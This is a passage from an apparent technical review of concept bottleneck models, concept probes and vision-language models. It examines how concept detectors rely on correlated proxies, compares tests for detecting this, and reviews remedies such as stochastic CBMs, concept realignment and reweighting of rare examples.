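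They then showed that the test can fail. They drew pictures of one shape each, described by ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position, and trained CBMs to sort them into five classes by shape and colour. They progressively lowered λ, the weight of the concept loss, so that training penalised mismatches with the concept labels less. The table gives the results for the standard joint CBM.

| Weight of the concept loss (λ) | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with swapped detector | Agreement with concept labels |
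|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models still classified the pictures almost perfectly, but swapped accuracy was no better than guessing among five classes. Swapped accuracy also varied widely from pair to pair, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute to each model having its own private code, so that a few pairs match by luck. The problem did not show in class accuracy, but it did show in concept accuracy, because agreement with the labels had dropped to near 50%. Unlike concept accuracy, swapping can detect private codes without any concept labels for the test images.

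Separately trained detectors can, however, all rely on the same proxy. Suppose that five detectors all predict a black bill from a black head. Their outputs agree, every label predictor uses them in the same way, and swapping them does not lower accuracy. In the extreme case, a detector identifies the species and outputs its listed attributes. The class-level labels fix those attributes for each species, so two such detectors would give identical outputs, with a swap drop of zero. Their outputs would also suit the label predictors very well. The joint models' label predictors named the species correctly 99.5% of the time when given the class-level labels themselves.

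Checking each concept separately can also miss the problem. If a detector predicts one concept by copying another that is equally common, its balanced accuracy is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two. This is below 60% only when r is below 0.2, so a detector could copy a more strongly correlated concept and still count as reliable.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also gave the label predictors the correct concept labels in scrambled order, and accuracy fell to 0.5%. They took this as evidence that the label predictor relies on the detected concepts and not on incidental correlations. The result shows that the label predictor depends on each concept value being in the right position, but the test uses no images, so it doesn't show what the detectors respond to.

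The result on CUB is therefore compatible with the occlusion tests, in which hiding one part of the bird mattered hardly more than hiding another. The models agree on what each concept value means for the species, but this may well be because they all use the same substitutes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez allow for this possibility. They explain that training on concept labels is not a complete answer, because if wings always appear against a blue background, a detector may use the background.

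Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave five detectors a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, which the model then misidentified as a Shiny Cowbird. All five predicted black plumage with high confidence, but their outputs for grey legs were about 0.02, 0.6, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez blamed the wrong answer on this one disputed concept. But the outputs for an all-purpose bill followed almost the same pattern, at 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. Legs and bills are far apart on a bird, and there is no obvious reason why a detector that predicts grey legs should also predict an all-purpose bill. The pattern would make sense if the detectors inferred different species and predicted the legs and bill typical of each. One photograph can't establish that, but counting how often disagreements line up this way would be an easy test for reliance on the class.

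### Benchmarks that can control the correlation

The tests above are either limited to the combinations a dataset contains or need a way to alter its images. A generator that lets researchers choose the combinations would avoid both problems. The robots of Skirzyński and colleagues come close. The 7,680 robots cover every combination of nine body parts, and a user can set how often each robot appears. A researcher could therefore make round heads accompany antennae in 95% of the training robots, keep everything else independent, and test on robots that break this pattern.

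None of their demonstrations does this. The closest one varies the robots' feet, which come in ten shapes, only six of which appeared in training. One version of the CBM had a separate concept for each of those six. Every training robot had exactly one of these concepts, while 40% of the test robots had none. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, this CBM classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A CBM with a single concept for pointy or flat feet classified 91% and 93% correctly, respectively. The first CBM had no concept that could describe the new feet. Proxies can't explain its lower accuracy on them, because the corrections replaced the detectors' outputs.

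Their knee detector performed at chance because the pictures, only 32 pixels wide, were too coarse to show the knees. Ordinary test accuracy revealed this failure because knees were not correlated with anything else. If 95% of the robots with knees had had a closed mouth, and 95% of those without knees an open one, the detector could have reached 95% accuracy by using the mouth instead, and the failure would have gone unnoticed.

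Skirzyński and colleagues also measured interconcept leakage, using a score devised by Parisini and colleagues. It was 0.012 for the CBM, 0.024 for the CEM and 0.041 for the ProbCBM, from one training run each. The score misses copying between concepts that always occur together, and it becomes less sensitive well before the correlation is perfect. If the prediction for one balanced concept is an exact copy of the prediction for another, the two predictions share one bit of information. The true labels share none at a correlation of 0 and about 0.69 bits at 0.89, so the excess that reveals the copying falls from 1 bit to 0.31.

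*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) does vary the correlations, but in lists of numbers rather than images. Each example has five concepts that the model is trained to predict from labels, and others that are unlabeled. In one version of the data, all the concepts are independent. In another, they are all correlated. In a third, concepts are correlated within each group but not between the two groups. An image benchmark with the same three settings could show whether a model predicts a concept from other listed concepts or from unlisted features, which the traffic-sign numerals left unresolved.

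### The tests compared

The table covers the tests described so far, including locality leakage, the worst-case search by Raman and colleagues for changes outside a concept's region.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Labelled test images | Concepts that the detector often gets wrong | Any proxy that also works in the test set |
| Split accuracy | Labelled images with all four combinations of two concepts | Confusion between two listed concepts | Pairs that never come apart; unlisted features; reliance on the class, if labels are class-level |
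| Uncorrelated test set or new combinations | Generated images, or real combinations kept out of training | Proxies that the new images separate from the concept | Proxies that still accompany the concept; generated images may lower scores for other reasons |
| Concept removal | A copy of each image without the concept | Predictions that don't require the concept | Proxies used alongside the concept; effects of the editing itself |
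| Masking, with an unrelated region as control | The location of each concept | Outputs that depend no more on the right region than on another | Proxies used alongside the concept; masks can also confuse the model |
| Pointing Game | An outline of each concept and a saliency method | Saliency maps that peak in the wrong place | Reliance on anything but the brightest point; faults of the saliency method |
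| Locality leakage | The location of each concept and an optimiser | Any sensitivity to pixels outside the region | Whether that sensitivity matters in ordinary images |
| Interconcept leakage | Concept labels | Predictions that reveal more about each other than the true labels do | Copying between concepts that always occur together |
| Detector swapping | Several separately trained models | Codes private to one model | Proxies that all the models share |

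## Do concept probes and vision-language models have the same problem?

Concept probes and vision-language models can also rely on accompanying features instead of the concept, for partly different reasons. Labelling thousands of images with a hundred or more concepts is expensive, so researchers also use these methods to look for concepts in networks trained for other tasks. A concept probe needs only a few dozen examples of each concept, and a vision-language model needs none because it compares the image with a written description.

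### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a trained network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point z in a space with many dimensions. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed representing a concept as a direction in that space. The usual method is to collect the activations of some images with the concept and some without it, then fit a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two groups. The probe predicts "present" when

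v · z + b > 0,

where v is a list of weights and b is a constant. The vector v is the concept activation vector (CAV), and the network itself does not change. Researchers use CAVs to measure how much a concept influences a network's classifications, to edit images, and to build bottleneck models from existing networks.

Researchers usually judge a CAV by its probe's accuracy on held-out images, but as with a CBM, that accuracy can be high for the wrong reasons. Small training sets make this worse. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, on the activations of the image classifier ResNet50. Each probe had 50 images with the object and 50 without it. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, because there were far more activations than images. Many different directions would have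 separated them, so the training images were not enough to determine which direction represented the object.

### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes that were wrong on purpose. For the concept "horse", they took these steps:

1. They trained an ordinary probe on images with and without horses.
2. They ran it on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as "horse".
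3. They trained a new probe to separate those 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses.

The new probe's direction is a false positive CAV. On test sets where half the images contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false positive probes 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes trained without any examples of the concept still beat guessing by 24 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary probes.

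The two kinds of direction were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

These results show that a probe can be fairly accurate without representing its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also concluded that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, but that is harder to establish with this method. The training images for the false positive probe were chosen using the ordinary probe's predictions, so the two directions would be somewhat similar whatever the ordinary probe had learned. A false positive may also share real features with the concept. If the horse probe classifies a cow as a horse, the false positive probe can learn to detect four legs and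 a long muzzle, which horses also have.

Visualisations gave more direct evidence. Images optimised to match the "car" direction contained road and vegetation. Maps of the evidence for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

### What to measure instead of probe accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure. The first, hard accuracy, is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that lack the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may be because an object pasted onto a random scene looks unnatural. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, although their lower starting accuracy left less room for a drop.

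The segmentation score measures where a probe's evidence comes from. Each position in the image contributes separately to the sum v · z, and the score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. It averaged 0.161 for ordinary probes. Evidence spread evenly over the image would score the same as the share of the image that the objects fill, so interpreting the average requires knowing that share.

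The third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the probe's output stays the same after a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

Ordinary probes scored 0.938 for robustness to background changes, even though the same kind of change had ruined their accuracy. The high score is misleading because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a random direction is almost perpendicular to any change and would score close to 1. The robustness score may help compare two probes, but hard accuracy is much better for identifying a bad one.

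The ordinary probes had still learned something about their concepts. Moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. A CAV can therefore mix the concept with its usual surroundings, and probe accuracy does not measure how much of each it contains.

### How correlated concepts come to share a direction

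Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied what happens when the accompanying feature is another concept on the list. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as "moustache" and "wearing necktie". Their kind of CAV amounts to the average activation of the images with the concept minus the average of the images without it, and doesn't require fitting a classifier.

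A small calculation shows why these directions overlap. Suppose that a network represents neckties and moustaches by two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂. Suppose also that each attribute appears in half of the pictures and that their correlation is r. Moustaches then appear in (1 + r)/2 of the pictures with neckties and in (1 − r)/2 of those without, a difference of r. The two CAVs are therefore

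v₁ = u₁ + r · u₂ and v₂ = u₂ + r · u₁,

and their cosine similarity is 2r/(1 + r²). At a correlation of 0.5, the similarity is already 0.8, even though this network keeps the two attributes completely separate. The mixing comes from the pictures used to find the directions. Using more pictures with the same correlation doesn't help, because the averages settle on these same values. A classifier can do better, since a few pictures of neckties without moustaches can change its weights. This fits a finding by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues that the accuracy of classifier probes kept improving with more training data, while that of probes based on averages did not.

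In CelebA, concepts with correlated labels tended to have similar directions. For example, the directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were close together. Some of that overlap may be legitimate, because a smile raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth.

The rendered birds of FunnyBirds are a clearer case because a beak and a tail have no visible connection. Erogullari and colleagues paired each type of beak with one tail in 70% of its pictures and with each of two other tails in 15%. Assuming all four beaks were equally common, the correlation between the first beak and its usual tail was only about 0.53. The directions for the paired beaks and tails overlapped here too.

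Overlapping directions cause the most obvious trouble in image editing. Erogullari and colleagues used a network that encodes a face as a list of numbers and can redraw the face from an edited list. When they added the "necktie" direction to the encoding, the new picture had a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. In the calculation above, adding s times v₁ also adds s × r of the moustache direction, so a stronger edit brings a stronger moustache. A necktie direction trained to be perpendicular to the others mostly avoided these additions, which supports the view that the overlap caused them. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, with no count of how often the extra features appeared.

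Removing a concept can also lower a network's accuracy. In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp, and its accuracy dropped when every test picture had one. Subtracting the timestamp direction from the network's activations raised its accuracy on those pictures only slightly and significantly lowered its accuracy on clean ones.

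Erogullari and colleagues attributed the damage to other concepts mixed into the timestamp direction, and their maps showed that this direction responded to the white box. But the clean pictures contained neither boxes nor timestamps, so losing information about the box cannot explain the lower accuracy on them. Blond hair is a more likely explanation. Timestamps were 80 times as common on pictures of blond people, so an average over pictures with timestamps is largely an average over blond people. Subtracting the timestamp direction would therefore remove some of the evidence for blond hair, which the network had to recognise.

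### Matching a picture with a description

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns texts into vectors. Training on a very large number of captioned images brings the vectors of matching images and texts closer together. To test an image for a concept, one measures the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a phrase such as "blue crown". This is close to what a probe does, except that the direction comes from the text network instead of a classifier fitted to labelled examples.

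Vision-language models therefore don't depend on a small sample of labelled images, but captions have correlations of their own. People who post a photograph of a Blue Jay are more likely to write the bird's name than to describe its crown. A model trained on such captions probably gets far more practice at recognising the species than at checking the colour of each part.

Bader and colleagues tested six of these models on SUB, their set of bird pictures, each with one attribute replaced. For each picture, the model chose from all the attributes in the relevant group, such as every crown colour, plus "none". The table shows how often each model chose the new attribute and how often it chose the original.

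| Model | New attribute chosen | Old attribute chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 22.5% |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| Random choice | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| People | 92.4% | 2.7% |

The best model, EVA-CLIP, found the new attribute in fewer than half of the pictures. It chose the old attribute 22.4% of the time, compared with roughly 6% if its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other options. People rarely made this mistake, so the old attribute was not visible in most of the pictures.

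Bader and colleagues described this as the same problem as in CBMs, though to a lesser extent. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the CBMs classified each attribute separately as present or absent, while the vision-language models chose one attribute from a group. The vision-language models may also have chosen the old attribute for a reason other than the species. A Blue Jay with a yellow crown still has blue wings and a blue back, so a model that matches "blue" and "crown" separately could choose "blue crown". Either way, something other than the crown's colour determined the answer.

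Label-free CBMs inherit these weaknesses if they rely on such scores. To build one, researchers have a language model list concepts for the classes, then use a vision-language model instead of human labels to teach the network those concepts. Raman and colleagues ran their masking test on a label-free CBM using CUB. Its outputs changed by 0.053 on average when a mask hid the part that the concept describes, and by 0.052 when the mask hid an unrelated part. The standard CBM's outputs also changed by almost the same amount in both cases, but the label-free CBM classified the species more accurately (74.6% against 67.1%).

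### Models that answer questions about a picture

The vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B must have been able to recognise the new attributes in SUB, because Bader and colleagues used it to select the images. It takes an image and a question and writes an answer, so it can process the two together. CLIP, by contrast, compresses the image into one vector without using the question.

SUB isn't an independent test of InternVL, however, because it contains only pictures that InternVL got right. Of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute that Bader and colleagues generated, 831 had enough correct answers to pass this filter. The generator may have failed to draw the others, or InternVL may have failed to recognise them. Volunteers later confirmed that InternVL was nearly always right when it reported the new attribute, but their check didn't measure how often it missed an attribute that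 was there.

No published study from 2026 appears to test newer multimodal models on SUB, or on other pictures of birds with a single attribute replaced, but there are tests on similar pictures of other things. *CounterCount* (2026), for example, pairs an ordinary picture with one that differs only in the number of some part, such as a cat with two extra tails.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures of animals, everyday objects, fashion items and brain scans. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Nearly all the errors on altered pictures matched what is usually true of the object. Such errors made up 51.3% of GPT-5's answers, while other errors made up 2.0%. Both models date from 2025 and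 have newer successors.

The prompts made this failure more likely because they drew attention to the usual pattern before asking about the picture. Sun and colleagues therefore call the results a stress test, which may overstate how often the models make such mistakes in normal use. Difficulty making out visual details doesn't seem to fully explain the errors, though. An enlarged view of the relevant region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5, but many errors remained. Neither view raised the accuracy of any of the six open models by more than half a point on average.

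In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are unable to see the unusual attribute or have the ability but fail to use it. Their pictures included animals in the wrong colour and traffic signs in the wrong shape, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. GTSRB has no such stop signs.

They gave each model 16 example pictures with the correct answers before asking the question. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, the examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on unusual pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Its gains on unusual pictures were 18.9 points for colour and 15.6 for shape. The examples did not change the model's weights, so it must already have been able to recognise many of the attributes it had been getting wrong. Part of the gain may come from a clearer task, because the examples also show that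 the question is about the particular animal pictured and that some animals will be strange.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues identified the parts of the model's internal image representation that corresponded to the familiar answer, such as those encoding "peacock" when the question was about the number of legs. They then blocked those parts without giving the model any examples. For Qwen3-VL 32B, this raised accuracy by 15.0 points on colour and 6.2 on shape, more than blocking the same number of random parts did. Recognising the object had therefore interfered with identifying its attributes, much as recognising a species seems to do in a CBM.

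The worked examples helped less where the model's basic ability was weak. They did not reliably improve its counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar animal could mislead it. They also cannot directly fix the label-free CBMs described above, because a CLIP score compares one image with one text and cannot take worked examples as input.

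## Is it always wrong to predict one concept from another?

In most pictures, knowing which concepts usually occur together helps. Recognising a peacock, for example, interferes with counting its legs only when the number of legs is unusual. Some researchers argue that concept-based models should make more use of these correlations.

### The case for using correlations

Suppose that 10% of all birds have a white tail, but 90% of white-chested birds do. A photograph shows a white chest and a blurred tail, and a white tail is twice as likely as a dark one to produce such a blurred patch. For a detector that ignores the chest and uses only the patch, the odds of a white tail are 2 × 1/9, a probability of 18%. With the chest, which supplies most of the evidence, the odds are 2 × 9, a probability of 95%.

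A correlation used this way does little harm when a bird lacks the usual combination of features. If the tail is in focus and looks 1,000 times more like a dark tail than a white one, the odds of a white tail are 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%, despite the white chest. The detectors that reported a blue crown on a bird with a clearly yellow one did not combine the correlation with the visible evidence in this way.

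People also rely on relations between concepts when they reason. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) cites cognitive science research on this. In its own examples, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices.

The most practical argument for predicting one concept from another is that a single correction can then update related concepts. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a yellow warbler whose main colour the model gets wrong. Once a person tells the model that the bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too. In a standard CBM, the crown prediction doesn't change, so the person has to correct each yellow part separately.

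### Do models already capture these relations?

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tested whether existing models represent related concepts in similar ways. They took one vector for each concept, either a concept activation vector from a probe or the average of a CEM's vectors over images with the concept. On CUB, they listed the three nearest neighbours of each vector and ran four tests:

- Stability: whether training again with a different random seed gives the same neighbours.
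- Robustness: whether the neighbours stay the same after a small change to the data (noise in the images and 1% of the concept labels flipped).
- Responsiveness: whether the neighbours change when random values replace the images and labels.
- Faithfulness: whether the neighbours are concepts with a similar influence on the predicted class.

For comparison, the same tests were run on vectors made from the concept labels alone. Two of these vectors are close together when their concepts often occur together. The best possible score is 1.

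| Source of the vectors (CUB) | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Concept labels | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

A list of three neighbours picked at random from the other 111 concepts would have an average overlap of 3/111, or 0.027, with another list. The CEM and the probes are therefore about as stable as a random choice. Their high responsiveness means little, because random lists would also change almost completely.

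These scores do not show that the detectors ignore other concepts. The tests compare the vectors with each other, but whether a detector relies on a proxy depends on which parts of the image affect its output. A detector of bill colour can rely on the head even if its vector is far from the one for head colour. A model can therefore have the drawbacks of correlated concepts even if its vectors give no usable information about how those concepts are related.

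Such a record is useful when someone corrects a concept. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik wrote a procedure that estimates each uncorrected concept from the true values of the most similar corrected ones. Using similarities from the dataset's labels, the procedure raised a CEM's species accuracy on CUB when people had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Using similarities the CEM or the probes had learned, it lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

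Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik also varied the correlation itself, using handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual colour. The share of pictures with the usual colour ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest had random colours. As the share rose, a CEM became more accurate on concepts and classes, and corrections helped it more. They explain that the model can predict the digit from its colour, which gives it a second source of information.

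The experiment supports the claim that correlations make concepts easier to predict as long as the correlations hold, but it does not test what happens when a "7" breaks the correlation by appearing in the usual colour of a "2".

### Passing a correction on

A stochastic CBM (SCBM), the design that Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed, has an explicit record of how concepts vary together. For each image x, it predicts a normal distribution over the raw scores η of all the concepts:

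η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The mean μ(x) contains one score per concept, as in a standard CBM. The covariance matrix Σ(x) describes which scores are likely to be wrong together. The model draws scores from this distribution, turns them into probabilities with a sigmoid, and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept. A penalty in the loss discourages unnecessary relations between concepts.

When a person corrects concept 1, its score changes from μ₁ to a new value η₁′, and the mean score of concept 2 becomes

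μ₂ + (Σ₁₂ / Σ₁₁) · (η₁′ − μ₁).

Suppose that the score for "mainly yellow" is −1 (27%) and the score for "yellow crown" is −0.5 (38%). Each score has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a correction raises the first score to 2, the second rises by 0.8 × 3 to 1.9, or 87%. The second score moves in proportion to the change in the first, so confirming a concept the model already predicted confidently changes little.

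To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues set its score, η₁′, to the 95th percentile of the training outputs. If that percentile is 2 and the model already gives "yellow" a score of 3, confirming that the bird is yellow lowers the score and makes the model less likely to predict a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by moving the score only in the direction of the correction, within a 99% confidence region around the prediction.

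In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) add the covariance to an already trained CBM. They freeze the model, use its concept scores as the mean and train only a small module that predicts the covariance. This took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for an SCBM trained from scratch.

Concept realignment uses a small network instead of the normal distribution. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train this network to take the corrected values and the detector's remaining outputs, and return new values for the uncorrected concepts. The network learns from simulated corrections on labelled images, and it also works with a frozen CBM. After each update, the system selects the concept whose output is now closest to 50% for the person to check next.

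The table shows the measured gains on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal described by 85 concepts. In the realignment rows, a correction on CUB covers a whole group of concepts.

| Method | Dataset | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCBM | CUB | Species accuracy before any correction | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Post-hoc SCBM | CUB | Species accuracy before any correction | 67.4% | 68.4% |
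| Post-hoc SCBM | CUB | Area under the curve of species accuracy during corrections (maximum 1) | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Realignment | CUB | Corrections needed to cut the concept loss tenfold | 23 | 11 |
| Realignment | CUB | Corrections needed for 93.9% species accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Realignment | AwA2 | Corrections needed to cut the concept loss tenfold | over 60 | about 16 |
| Realignment | AwA2 | Corrections needed for 98% class accuracy | 19 | 12 |

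Vandenhirtz and colleagues show the effect of corrections on the SCBM only as curves. These rise more steeply than those of a standard CBM, especially over the first few corrections. The SCBM's concept probabilities were also better calibrated on CUB, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.85 points instead of 2.44.

These savings are real, but part of them may come from how the datasets are labeled. In both CUB and AwA2, the class determines every concept label, so a few corrections can identify the class and with it all the other labels. Six well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to tell 50 animals apart. An update that fills in the attributes of the species also counts as correct even when the individual bird lacks one of them.

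The results on CelebA, where the labels describe individual photographs, fit this explanation. Realignment reduced the area under the concept-loss curve from 4.26 to 1.13 on AwA2, but only from 1.59 to 1.52 on CelebA. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to CelebA's noisy labels and small number of concepts (eight), which may be the whole reason. Class-level labels can't explain all the gains, since the SCBM also gained from corrections on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals, for which CLIP had labelled each picture separately.

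### What a hidden proxy costs

One objection to predicting one concept from another is that it can mislead the reader. Someone who reads "the bill is black" will assume that the model found the bill and that it looked black. If the model inferred the color from other features, its output means only that birds like this usually have black bills, which is a different claim even if both are correct equally often. In their paper on locality, Raman and colleagues reject the idea that ignoring locality is a benefit, which they list among the "misconceptions" about it. They argue that ignoring locality blurs the line between concepts and labels and makes the predictions less robust.

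Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik worked on both this paper and the study of inter-concept relationships, so they have argued for using correlations and against relying on them. These positions are compatible because their procedure for corrections looks up the relations after the detector has finished.

A hidden proxy makes an explanation look better supported than it is. Suppose a black head, a black bill and black wings are independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds of a species. Someone who reads all three in the output would multiply the odds by 27. But if the detectors for the bill and the wings both rely on the head alone, the three concepts amount to one piece of evidence, and the odds should only triple.

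Predicting one concept from another also makes human corrections less effective. Suppose a shadow makes a brown head look black, and the bill detector predicts bill color from head color. A person corrects the head, but the label predictor of a standard CBM still receives "black bill", an error with the same cause. The output doesn't show that the two errors are connected. Asking the person about the most uncertain concepts first doesn't help, because a bill color inferred confidently from the species will be among the last concepts checked.

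The third drawback arises when concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations, as they did in the bird and traffic sign images. Such images may be few, but they can be the ones for which someone wanted a concept detector. If a biologist searched a collection for birds with abnormal plumage, the detector would assign each bird the normal plumage of its species. Similarly, for the lung lesions and support devices mentioned above, a hypothetical detector that reported a lesion whenever it found a device would look accurate in a hospital where the two go together, but it could miss the lesion in a patient who had not yet been treated and so had no device.

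### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept a model that first outputs what it detected in the image and then infers the rest in a separate, visible step. A reader could then see that the tail was hidden and that the model predicted "white" from the chest. The two sides disagree about whether the detector may make that inference itself, showing only the result.

Training an SCBM does not guarantee that the mean handles only detection and the covariance handles the relations between concepts. It fits both to the same correlated labels, and a correct prediction lowers the loss whichever part produced it. If the mean can predict the tail from the chest, little uncertainty about the tail remains for the covariance to explain.

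*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a limitation of this kind. Its model adds unnamed "residual" variables to the SCBM to carry information missing from the list of concepts. Concepts and residuals can vary together from image to image through their means, while their covariance within each image stays small. The same reasoning applies to two named concepts. The detectors for chest and tail could agree on every photograph because both use the chest, yet correcting one would barely change the prediction for the other. The user would then get the hidden proxy without the benefit of shared corrections.

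A good covariance should also depend on what is visible. Correcting the chest should change the tail's prediction a great deal if the tail is hidden, but hardly at all if it is in full view. One version from Vandenhirtz and colleagues uses the same covariance matrix for all images, so it cannot make this distinction. In the yellow warbler calculation, it would raise the crown's score by 2.4 whether the crown was hidden or visibly brown. Their other version, which uses a separate matrix for each image, can make the distinction in principle. But CUB's labels stay the same when a part is out of view, so training on them does little to teach it, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues expect this version to learn the structure of the classes on CUB.

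Shared corrections can make concept predictions worse. On AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that their model's concept predictions worsened slightly after the first few corrections, then recovered as the corrections continued. An ordinary SCBM showed a similar dip on the full list of concepts. The researchers don't explain the dip, but they set corrected scores by percentiles, the rule that can push related concepts in the wrong direction.

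The post-hoc SCBM and realignment come closer to making the second step visible, because each can leave the detector frozen. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that switching off the covariance module restores the original CBM's predictions exactly, so a user could compare the outputs before and after the inference. But the user can't assume that the earlier output describes only what was visible, because the frozen detector learned from the same labels and keeps any proxy it learned. If it already infers the tail from the chest, the user is comparing one inference with another.

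Another design puts the relations in a graph that people can read. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAM, a model that lets its designer choose which concepts may influence which others. For pictures of clothing, "clothes" can influence "tops", and "tops" can influence the class "T-shirt". CREAM blocks all other connections between concepts, and a correction can spread along the permitted ones.

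The graph shows the intended reasoning more clearly than a covariance matrix does, but it too is applied after much of the detection is done. CREAM takes the features that a pretrained network has computed from the whole image and divides them into one vector for each concept. Each concept then receives its own vector and those of its parents in the graph. Blocking the link from "chest" to "tail" stops the tail output from using the chest's vector, but the tail's own vector can still contain information about the chest.

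One could test whether any of these models separates detection from inference by hiding the tail and examining the output of each step. If the steps are separate, the detector's output for "white tail" should become uncertain, and only the inference from the chest should make it confident again. The gains in accuracy, concept loss and calibration don't show whether this happens, because all three are measured only by comparing outputs with labels.

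## Which remedies work, and how far?

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a remedy works, because a detector can become more accurate by relying more heavily on a proxy. Tests that hide a concept, or separate it from the features that usually accompany it, are more informative. Researchers have run these tests on only some of the proposed remedies, and mostly with generated images.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

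When two concepts nearly always occur together, a detector can learn to tell them apart only from the independent samples. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on these samples by a constant weight to increase their effect on training. They used rendered scenes with one correlated pair of shapes at a time, and trained a separate network for each shape and each weight. The table shows the accuracy on uncorrelated test images. The last column gives the independent samples' share of the total weight, assuming each shape appears in half of the images.

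| Shape tested | Usual companion | Correlation | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 | 43% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 | 41% |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 | 30% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 | 36% |

At a correlation of 0.94, independent samples make up (1 − 0.94)/2, or 3%, of the data. With a weight of 14, they count as 0.03 × 14 = 0.42, against 0.97 for the other images, so their share rises to 0.42/1.39, or about 30%. An icosphere detector that copied the torus would then be right on about 70% of the weighted data instead of 97%. Copying would be equally accurate on unweighted data with a correlation of 0.4.

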